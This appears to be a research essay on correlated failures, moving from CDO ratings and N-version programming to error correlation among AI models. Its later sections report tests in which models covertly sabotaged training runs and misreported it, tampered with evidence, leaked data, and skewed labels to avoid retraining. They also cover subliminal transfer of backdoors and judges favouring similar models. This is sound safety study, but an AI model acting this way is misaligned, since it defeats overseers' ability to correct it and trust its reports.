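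According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts* on Moody's, the company allowed a looser standard for some CDOs in April 2004, weeks after an internal memo warned that it might not be able to compete under its existing AAA standard. Moody's later extended the looser standard to others and never announced it to the market. The effect seems to have been small. Moody's said that removing the looser standard from its rating software in 2010 made the results about half a step stricter at the AAA level, whereas the average downgrade in 2008 was more than five steps.

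Judgement outside the models may have done more damage. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that the direct output of a rating agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received. Following the model more closely, despite its flaws, would have produced better ratings, which counts against a purely technical explanation.

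But banks such as Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS also kept large amounts of the top tranches and had some of the largest losses, which is hard to explain if they knew the ratings were wrong. Both explanations probably hold. The models made the top tranches look safe, and because of the fees, few people had a reason to question the models.

The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later found that mortgage securities issued without a government guarantee had lost less than $350 billion through December 2013, about 6.5% of their market value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) quotes an average loss of 0.42% on AAA securities backed by subprime loans, compared with 2.2% on AAA securities backed by loans to the most creditworthy borrowers.

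These figures don't show that the ratings of CDOs were sound, because they cover only the first round of securities. The two results fit the simulation by Coval and colleagues. When default risk doubled, the senior tranches of the original pools lost almost nothing, but the middle tranche of the second pool lost half its expected payout. The senior tranche of the second pool kept its AAA rating at that point but dropped to B when default risk reached 12.5%. Even the 0.42% loss was high for the top grade, since Fitch expected only about 0.2% of AAA corporate bonds to default within ten years, and investors rarely lose everything in a default.

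Thousands of securities that all depended on national house prices were, in effect, tested only once. A worse fall in prices could have made their average loss much larger.

Disagreement about correlation can also help explain why the securities were so popular. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the tranches of a CDO were together worth more than the pooled mortgages. Broer shows that this can happen even if investors are right on average. Those who expect low correlation pay more for senior claims, those who expect high correlation pay more for junior ones, and the seller collects the higher price for each. Disagreement about default probabilities does not raise the combined price much.

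### Senior and junior claims in AI risk

Assuming that defaults are independent, or less correlated than they are, understates the risk of senior claims and overstates the risk of junior ones. A senior claim is like a developer whose protections must all fail before a catastrophe happens, while a junior claim is like a world where one developer's failure is enough to cause one.

If ten developers each have a 5% chance of failing, a copula with a score correlation of 0.2 gives a 33.8% chance that at least one fails, compared with 40.1% under independence. The chance that all ten fail rises from one in ten trillion to about one in 1.4 million. The lesson from the mortgage collapse that ignoring correlation hides danger therefore applies to the chance that all ten fail, but not to the chance that at least one fails, which is higher under independence.

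Safety claims that combine several weak protections into one strong one resemble the second round of pooling. If a developer estimates the reliability of each protection from the same set of tests, a flaw in those tests makes all the estimates wrong, and the combined estimate is further off than any of them. Coval and colleagues recommend treating default probabilities and correlations as uncertain, which would leave far fewer securities with an AAA rating. Treating the reliability of protections the same way would lower the confidence anyone could claim in a stack of them.

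Senior claims also tend to fail when the whole economy does badly. Coval and colleagues compare buying them to selling insurance against economic disaster, because the buyer earns a steady return in ordinary years and takes large losses in a disaster. Protections against AI could similarly fail when they are most needed, after a treacherous turn, so a clean record in ordinary use is little evidence that they would hold, just as the quiet years before 2007 were little evidence that the top tranches were safe.

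In practice, junior claims gained less from correlation than the arithmetic implies. In the simulation, their expected payout rises with correlation if the default risk stays at 5%, but falls by 55% if it doubles. In 2007 and 2008, defaults were more correlated and more common than investors had assumed. Similarly, a flaw shared by AI developers would raise the risk of at least one failure if it added to their existing risks, as the flawed tool did in the earlier example.

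## Experiments on whether separately written software fails independently

Researchers can have many people write the same program separately and count how often the programs fail on the same input. A comparable experiment isn't possible with loan defaults, because nobody can rerun a housing market.

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, a document stating what the program must do, without talking to one another. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Airbus has used separately written versions in the flight controls of its A320. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and do so independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

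### The experiment of 1986

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published one of the best-known tests of this assumption in 1986, according to *Modelling software design diversity*, a survey by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001). Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The program had to check 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size.

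Knight and Leveson accepted a program if it passed 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set of cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from a reference program's.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million. If the programs failed independently, the chance of two or more failing on the same input would be 1 minus the chances of no failure and of exactly one failure, which can be calculated from the individual failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, gives 127 as the expected number of such inputs. Knight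 and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistakes as each other. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but not for 180 degrees. This omission caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

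### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students said that the experiment had not tested the method. They described N-version programming as a rigorous process with rules for team isolation, testing and documentation, and said that Knight and Leveson had instead measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers." They also said that a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages had produced different results, with very few identical faults.

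In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had found no evidence that the UCLA researchers ever tested for independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the code, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, and a vote among the programs depends only on whether they do. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities had also rejected independence, and its team included one of the critics. Knight and Leveson's student-written programs were more reliable than those in the NASA study, failing on 0.07% of inputs on average compared with 0.6%. Finally, the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

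The reply is convincing about independence, because the critics had no measurements that contradicted it. It does not establish how strongly failures would be correlated among professional programmers working on a large system, since all the experiments in the dispute used students and small programs. Inexperience probably does not fully explain the shared failures, because one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed together with one by a student who had none. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their particular problem.

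### Why working separately is not enough

Two programmers who never influence each other can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They considered all the programs that programmers might write from a given specification, and measured the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

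Pick two programs at random. On a particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². On a randomly chosen input, one program fails with probability E[θ], the average difficulty, and both fail with probability E[θ²]. By the definition of variance,

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Independence would give only the first term, E[θ]². The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Even an easy task therefore produces correlated failures if a few of its inputs are harder than the rest. This is the earlier formula for an unknown shared risk, with the difficulty of the input in place of the difficulty of alignment.

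Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, and between 10% and 70% of programs fail on each. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58% of the time. Two such programs both fail 0.37% of the time, 110 times the 0.0034% expected if they failed independently. If one program has failed, the input was probably one that many programs fail on, so the other has a 64% chance of having failed too.

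The model describes an average over many pairs of programs. Two particular programs might fail on entirely different inputs and so do better together than independence predicts, but someone choosing programs before testing them can't count on getting such a pair.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much voting reduces failures when some inputs are harder than others. In one example, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, up to 10% of programs fail on each of the rest, and the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. A vote among five programs makes failure about 100 times rarer, instead of the more than 100,000 times expected if they failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, compared with five under independence.

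Majority voting increases the chance of failure on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of five is wrong 68%. Adding programs therefore reduces the overall failure rate only if such inputs are rare enough.

### Different methods and negative covariance

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, the chance that both fail on a random input is

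E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance means the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose half of all inputs are about geometry and half about logic. Programs from method A fail on 9% of the geometry inputs and 1% of the logic inputs, and for method B the figures are reversed. Every program then fails on 5% of all inputs. Two programs from method A both fail on 0.41% of inputs, more than the 0.25% expected under independence. A program from method A and a program from method B both fail on only 0.09%.

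Real data offer little support for expecting a negative correlation. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from the 1986 experiment. They found a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case contrived. Estimating it also took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, more than any ordinary project would have. Littlewood and colleagues see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

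If two development methods are equally reliable and only one program has to work, a pair of programs written with different methods is, on average, at least as reliable as a pair written with the same method. This advantage can disappear if one method is much less reliable than the other. When two out of three programs must work, using three different methods can be worse than using one.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

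In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI systems that write and test code (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). They used these systems with 23 underlying models and asked each combination for a version in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200-case test. Ron and colleagues then ran those 48 programs on a million random inputs.

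Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 inputs should have made two or more of them fail, but 429 did.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
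| Average failures of one program, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting, if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Average failures of three programs voting, observed | about 40 | 131 |

The ratio of observed to expected coincident failures, 429 to 115 or about 3.7, understates how alike the agents' programs were. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often fail alongside others by chance, which raises the expected number. The excess was larger within a single language. Two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failed on 419 inputs, where independence predicted about three.

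Ron and colleagues also compared the programs in pairs. Among the 21 programs that failed at least once, 121 of the 210 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. For that many pairs to match, 16 of the programs must have had identical failures. The matches included programs in different languages and from different companies.

Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger when the points are nearly in a line. For two other conditions, the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers after rounding.

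Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle errors, where a program could fail because it followed a different reading of the specification from the reference program. The circle mistake looks more like the result of difficult geometry that leads most programmers to the same error, as Eckhardt and Lee's model describes.

Shape of Code's *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) examined a slightly different set of the agents' programs and found that 14 had exactly 421 wrong outputs each. The blog's author reran two of these, written in different languages by agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five new sets of a million inputs. Their totals of wrong outputs were not always equal but never differed by more than two, so the two programs probably contain very similar but not identical mistakes.

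### What voting gained

Voting reduced failures even though they were correlated. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 ways of choosing three of the 48 programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs, and three programs voting failed on 131. Of the trios, 68% never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program. The program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program, and the other 47 programs averaged only 173. It passed the acceptance test by luck, since a program that fails on about 1% of inputs has only a 12% chance of passing 200 random cases. Voting limited the damage, and no trio failed on more than 419 inputs. Voting could not correct the failures shared by the 16 programs with identical failures when two of them were in the same trio.

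Voting helped the students' programs more, reducing failures by a factor of about 17 on average. But Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain doesn't guarantee that a particular system will be more reliable.

Both experiments used one short specification. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, and the models may have seen solutions to this old problem in their training data. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five languages. A majority vote achieved 0.43 of the gain expected under independence with three programs and 0.44 with five, but less than 0.3 when all the programs came from one model. Voting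 among five programs raised the chance of a fully correct solution from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or the wording of the request.

### From programs to AI projects

AI developers who work separately are in a similar position to the students. A difficult task is enough to make their failures dependent, as in the earlier example of easy or hard alignment.

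The effect of correlated failures on cumulative risk depends on how many failures a catastrophe takes. In the 1986 experiment, correlation made joint failures ten times as common as independence predicts, but it reduced the chance of at least one failure by only about an eighth. At least one of the 27 programs failed on about 16,500 of the million inputs, compared with the 18,800 that independence predicts. If one failed AI project is enough for a catastrophe, a similar pattern of failures would leave the cumulative risk close to the figure calculated by assuming independence.

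A developer that adds a separately built monitor should expect some benefit, as with voting among separately written programs, but far less than if the two failed independently. Separate AI projects don't gain in the same way, because voting relies on a computer discarding the odd answer out before anyone acts on it, and ten AI projects would produce ten systems that each act in the world.

A failure in these experiments was a wrong result from a short program, and researchers could count thousands of them without harm. The programs and their failures are too unlike an AI catastrophe to be used to estimate ρ for one. Even on the same specification, joint failures exceeded the number expected under independence by a factor of about ten for the students and less than four for the agents.

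## How similar the errors of different AI models are

When coding agents from several companies repeated the 1986 experiment, which was one small programming task, many of their programs failed on the same inputs. Other researchers have compared hundreds of models on thousands of test questions and found that models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. These researchers disagree about whether this happens because of what the developers share or because of the questions.

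### What developers share

AI developers share two obvious coupling factors. They use the transformer, a neural network that processes text by weighing how each word bears on the others, and they train on text from much of the same public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) lists both as possible reasons why models from different companies make similar errors, along with post-training based on people's ratings of a model's answers.

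Overlapping training text and similar post-training may combine to make models' answers alike. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models from more than twenty developers, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree." For that prompt, 95% of the answers were "oak", whereas 31% of American students in an older survey named oak first. Parikh also tested open models at several stages of training and found that the base models already tended to rank the common answer above its main alternatives. The first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers, raised one model's share of common answers from 23% to 54%, partly because a base model has to learn to answer questions at all. Later stages changed little.

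Some developers also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have adapted capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. If the stronger model has a flaw, models trained on its outputs may learn the same flaw.

Products built on the same base model make the most similar errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image recognition to a related language model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the test questions that both got wrong. But post-training can make such models answer differently. DeepSeek built its V3-0324 and V3.2 models on the same base, and their usual answers differed in 40 of Parikh's 96 categories.

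### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right. The data are the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University.

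| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Answer choices per question | 4 | 3 to 10, mostly 10 |
| Matching wrong answers, average pair | 60% | 42.3% |
| Matching wrong answers if models guessed at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Pairs that matched more often than random guesses | 97.5% | 100% |

They then estimated what makes a pair of models agree. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to the matching rate on the Hugging Face questions, but only 2.2 points on HELM. Having the same architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. After allowing for these factors, they found that if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the matching rate rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 points on HELM. Two very accurate models from rival companies are therefore likely to match more often than two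 mediocre models from one company.

Public information doesn't always show which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, but Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct link between them.

### Twenty employers and one applicant

Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated a quarter of the pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65.

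They used the ratings to simulate hiring. Every firm advertises the same job, ranks the applicants with a model and interviews the top quarter. An applicant gets no interview only if every firm rejects them, which is the all-failure condition. If 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all 20 used the same model, 75% would get none. For this outcome, the 20 firms with randomly chosen models were equivalent to between five and six independent ones, since 0.75^5.6 is about 20%.

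As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some of those rejections may be correct, because an applicant who suits the job poorly should be rejected everywhere. Applicants get five interviews each on average in all three cases, but under correlation more of them get none and others get more than five.

In a second simulation, 30 firms each hired one person from 60 applicants, so the number of people hired was fixed. Those hired got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere, and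 conclude that critics of shared algorithms have overstated the harm.

### Similar mistakes and AI oversight

A measure that uses all the questions, including those that models got right, gives a similar trend. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models choose the same answer with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would:

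CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probability each assigns to every option. The expected agreement is what that chance would be if each model gave the right answer its average probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on questions with four options. If they were independent, they would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong answer 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3), so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree 76% of the time, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48, or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

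Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors, as measured by CAPA. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that using an architecture other than the transformer may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

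Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, so Goel and colleagues tested whether a judge favours models that make similar mistakes to its own. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models. One judge, an Alibaba Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model as right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model as right 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked.

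As models become more accurate, two of them can be wrong together less often even if their errors become more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are wrong on 15.3% of questions. If each improves until it is wrong on only 10%, and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. But the second model is then a slightly weaker check on the first, because it is right on 45% of the questions the first gets wrong, down from 49%.

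### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Hard questions can make even unrelated models fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested how much of the agreement between models comes from this. It reanalysed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty. It treated every answer option as a separate item, so the difficulty estimates also reflected how tempting each wrong answer was. Agreement beyond what ability and difficulty predict then indicates that models are alike.

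Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had reached a different conclusion using a simpler check, in which similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

But Jo and colleagues showed that their method can hide real similarity between models' errors. It estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a blind spot shared by every model makes the question look hard. For example, they trained 40 closely related programs, called random forests, to predict people's incomes. When they analysed these programs alone, the errors seemed independent. The correlation among the 40 appeared when they added other kinds of programs that got different people wrong. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible statistical model of the questions can explain away any pattern of agreement.

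The HELM results did not settle which of the two explanations was right, possibly because the models were too alike to reveal what they share. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two clusters that matched their origins better than their accuracy or subject strengths, so some of the similarity there probably comes from shared components.

The errors of different models are correlated whether the cause is shared components or hard questions. Using models from different developers can reduce the correlation only if it comes from shared components.

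Some of the agreement between models' errors comes from faulty tests. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) compared 37 models on a set of multiple-choice questions and found that every pair shared wrong answers more often than chance predicts. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong answer. For six of those seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

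### Evidence of diversity

Some pairs of AI models make more similar errors than others, and whether two models come from the same company is a weak guide to how similar their errors are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a small experiment, found that a Google model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models used as judges. The correlation was 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges made from the same base model, with only the random starting point of their training changed.

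Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better predictor of shared errors than which company made the models. A compression program saves more space on two texts that share patterns, so they measured similarity by compressing pairs of answers from 38 models to open-ended prompts. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, using a score that is 0 when two models agree no more than chance predicts. The score averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than chance predicted. However, the estimate of chance accounted only for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, not for some questions being harder.

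Researchers also dispute whether models are becoming more alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from different developers give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also passed the earlier paper's main similarity threshold, because both answers responded to the same prompt. Ordinary pairs passed two to three times as often, so the shared prompt explained only part of the similarity.

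Parikh avoided that problem by counting identical words. The GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more of the common answers in successive releases, but several recent Claude models gave fewer. There was no clear overall trend among models of similar size. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared answers from 2024 to 2026 on three features. Each model's answers became more similar to one another, while answers from different models became less similar. Neither result contradicts the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, because an unusual choice of word or style is not an error.

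### Forecasts by models from three companies

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation. Spiro compares these figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and calls the three models a single oracle with noise.

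Spiro's method of calculating errors makes the correlations look more alarming than they are. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All three models faced the same outcomes, which pushes their errors in the same direction whatever they forecast. If two forecasters independently picked random numbers between 30% and 70% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. The comparison with humans is fair only if the earlier research that produced the human figures calculated errors in the same way.

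All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) counted only whether each forecast was right or wrong. The errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy.

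### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing every mention of an unwanted trait from one model's outputs may not stop a second model trained on them from acquiring the trait, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In one example, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The second model sometimes came to name cats as its favourite animal.

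The effect depended on the two models having the same base model. Cloud and colleagues explained that when two models begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's outputs, even if those outputs are numbers, tends to move its weights toward the other's. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that hidden triggers, known as backdoors, can pass between models in the same way.

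Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not strictly require a shared base model, but that sharing one matters a great deal. They used small open models and counted a transfer when the student's preference for an animal exceeded that of every comparison student, which had learned from numbers without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median gain in those runs |
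|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which suggests it isn't just a by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

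These results suggest one way a misaligned model could pass its goals to a successor. The danger is greatest when a developer reuses a base model or several companies build on the same open one. It appears much smaller between developers that train their own base models, but the results concern animal preferences in small models and may not hold for dangerous goals in large ones.

### From test answers to catastrophe

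Agreement on wrong answers is only indirect evidence about catastrophic failure. Multiple-choice tests measure knowledge and reasoning, but a model with excellent knowledge could still have harmful goals. Two models might make the same mistakes in chemistry but pursue different goals, or make unrelated mistakes but both learn to deceive their developers. Comparing misaligned behaviour in models from different developers would give more direct evidence.

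These studies also measure common errors, and a correlation between common errors does not carry over to failures as rare as a catastrophe would be. The errors of the nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39. If a Gaussian copula described those errors, the same underlying dependence would give a correlation of about 0.27 between failures with a 5% chance, and about 0.09 between failures with a chance of one in 1,000. But if the rare failures came from one hidden flaw in all the models, the correlation between them could be close to 1, regardless of the correlation measured in tests.

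The evidence applies more directly to protections than to the AI projects themselves, because a model that monitors another has to recognise bad answers and bad plans, which is close to what Goel and colleagues tested.

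## Whether misaligned behaviour appears together across developers

Several research groups have tested models from different developers in the same staged situations and recorded which models lied, cheated or sabotaged work. Bad behaviour in these tests can come from training methods that developers share, from the test design, or from one developer's own choices. Developers' attempts are more likely to fail together when the cause is shared training methods than when it is one developer's choices.

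### Four scenarios and six developers

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents with access to files, messages and tools. In three of the scenarios, an AI auditor played the people involved, each model was run 20 times per scenario, and a GPT-5.5 judge classified each run.

- Sabotage: the agent works at a fictional AI lab and has objected to a training run. It sabotages covertly if it secretly changes the run and presents it as normal.
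- Tampering: a founder who is closing his company wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The agent tampers if it alters records that could be evidence against him.
- Leaking: the agent finds that its company is publishing a misleading safety result, and managers tell it to drop the matter. It leaks if it sends confidential information outside the company without permission.

In the fourth scenario, the model decides whether another model followed its operator's instructions. The prompt warns that developers will use any "non-compliant" label to train the behaviour away. Every transcript shows a Claude model refusing on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" is always the correct label. Each model labelled transcripts 90 times.

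The table adds up the runs of each developer's models.

| Developer | Covert sabotage | Tampering | Leaking | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 of 100 | 14 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| OpenAI | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 11% |
| Google | 11 of 40 | 19 of 60 | 2 of 60 | 1% |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 12% |
| Moonshot AI | 1 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14% |
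| xAI | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | – |

All 11 of Google's cases of covert sabotage came from one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one run it replaced an input file with zeros, reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash never sabotaged covertly in 20 runs. This is only weak evidence that the behaviour was not common to all of the company's models, because Flash's true rate could still be as high as about 14%.

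Claude models were mainly responsible for the wrong labels. When Lynch and colleagues reversed the warning, so that developers would train away behaviour labelled "compliant", Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74.4% to 3.3%, so the expected consequence of the label was driving its answers. Other developers' models mostly labelled correctly when given the same warning. But the transcripts showed a Claude model defending values that other Claude models may share, and the researchers did not search equally hard for values that would sway other developers' models.

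Tampering was much more widespread. Four of the six developers had rates of 75% or more, and Google's three models tampered in 0 to 13 runs out of 20. Open defiance was also common in the sabotage scenario, where all 12 models tested sometimes stopped or altered the training run without permission and told the team.

The rates do not rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues developed the sabotage scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version developed against another model might have led that model to sabotage instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, which are too few runs to show whether suspecting a test affected its behaviour.

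If one agent from each developer went through the sabotage scenario once, with Gemini 3.1 Pro representing Google, the chance that at least one would commit covert sabotage would be about 57%, compared with 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. The other agents' good behaviour would not prevent a catastrophe that needed only one failure, but it would prevent one that required all six to fail.

### Similar averages

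In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) used 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, and ran each one 100 times per model. In one, an agent must promise not to use a restricted tool, then finds that using it would give a much better result. OpenAI measured how often each model schemed, for example by breaking such a promise or lying about it afterwards.

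OpenAI found "almost no difference between providers" on average, even though it had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller models. Models from the same company differed more clearly. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that no model seemed seriously misaligned in Anthropic's half of the exchange. o3 again did best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse.

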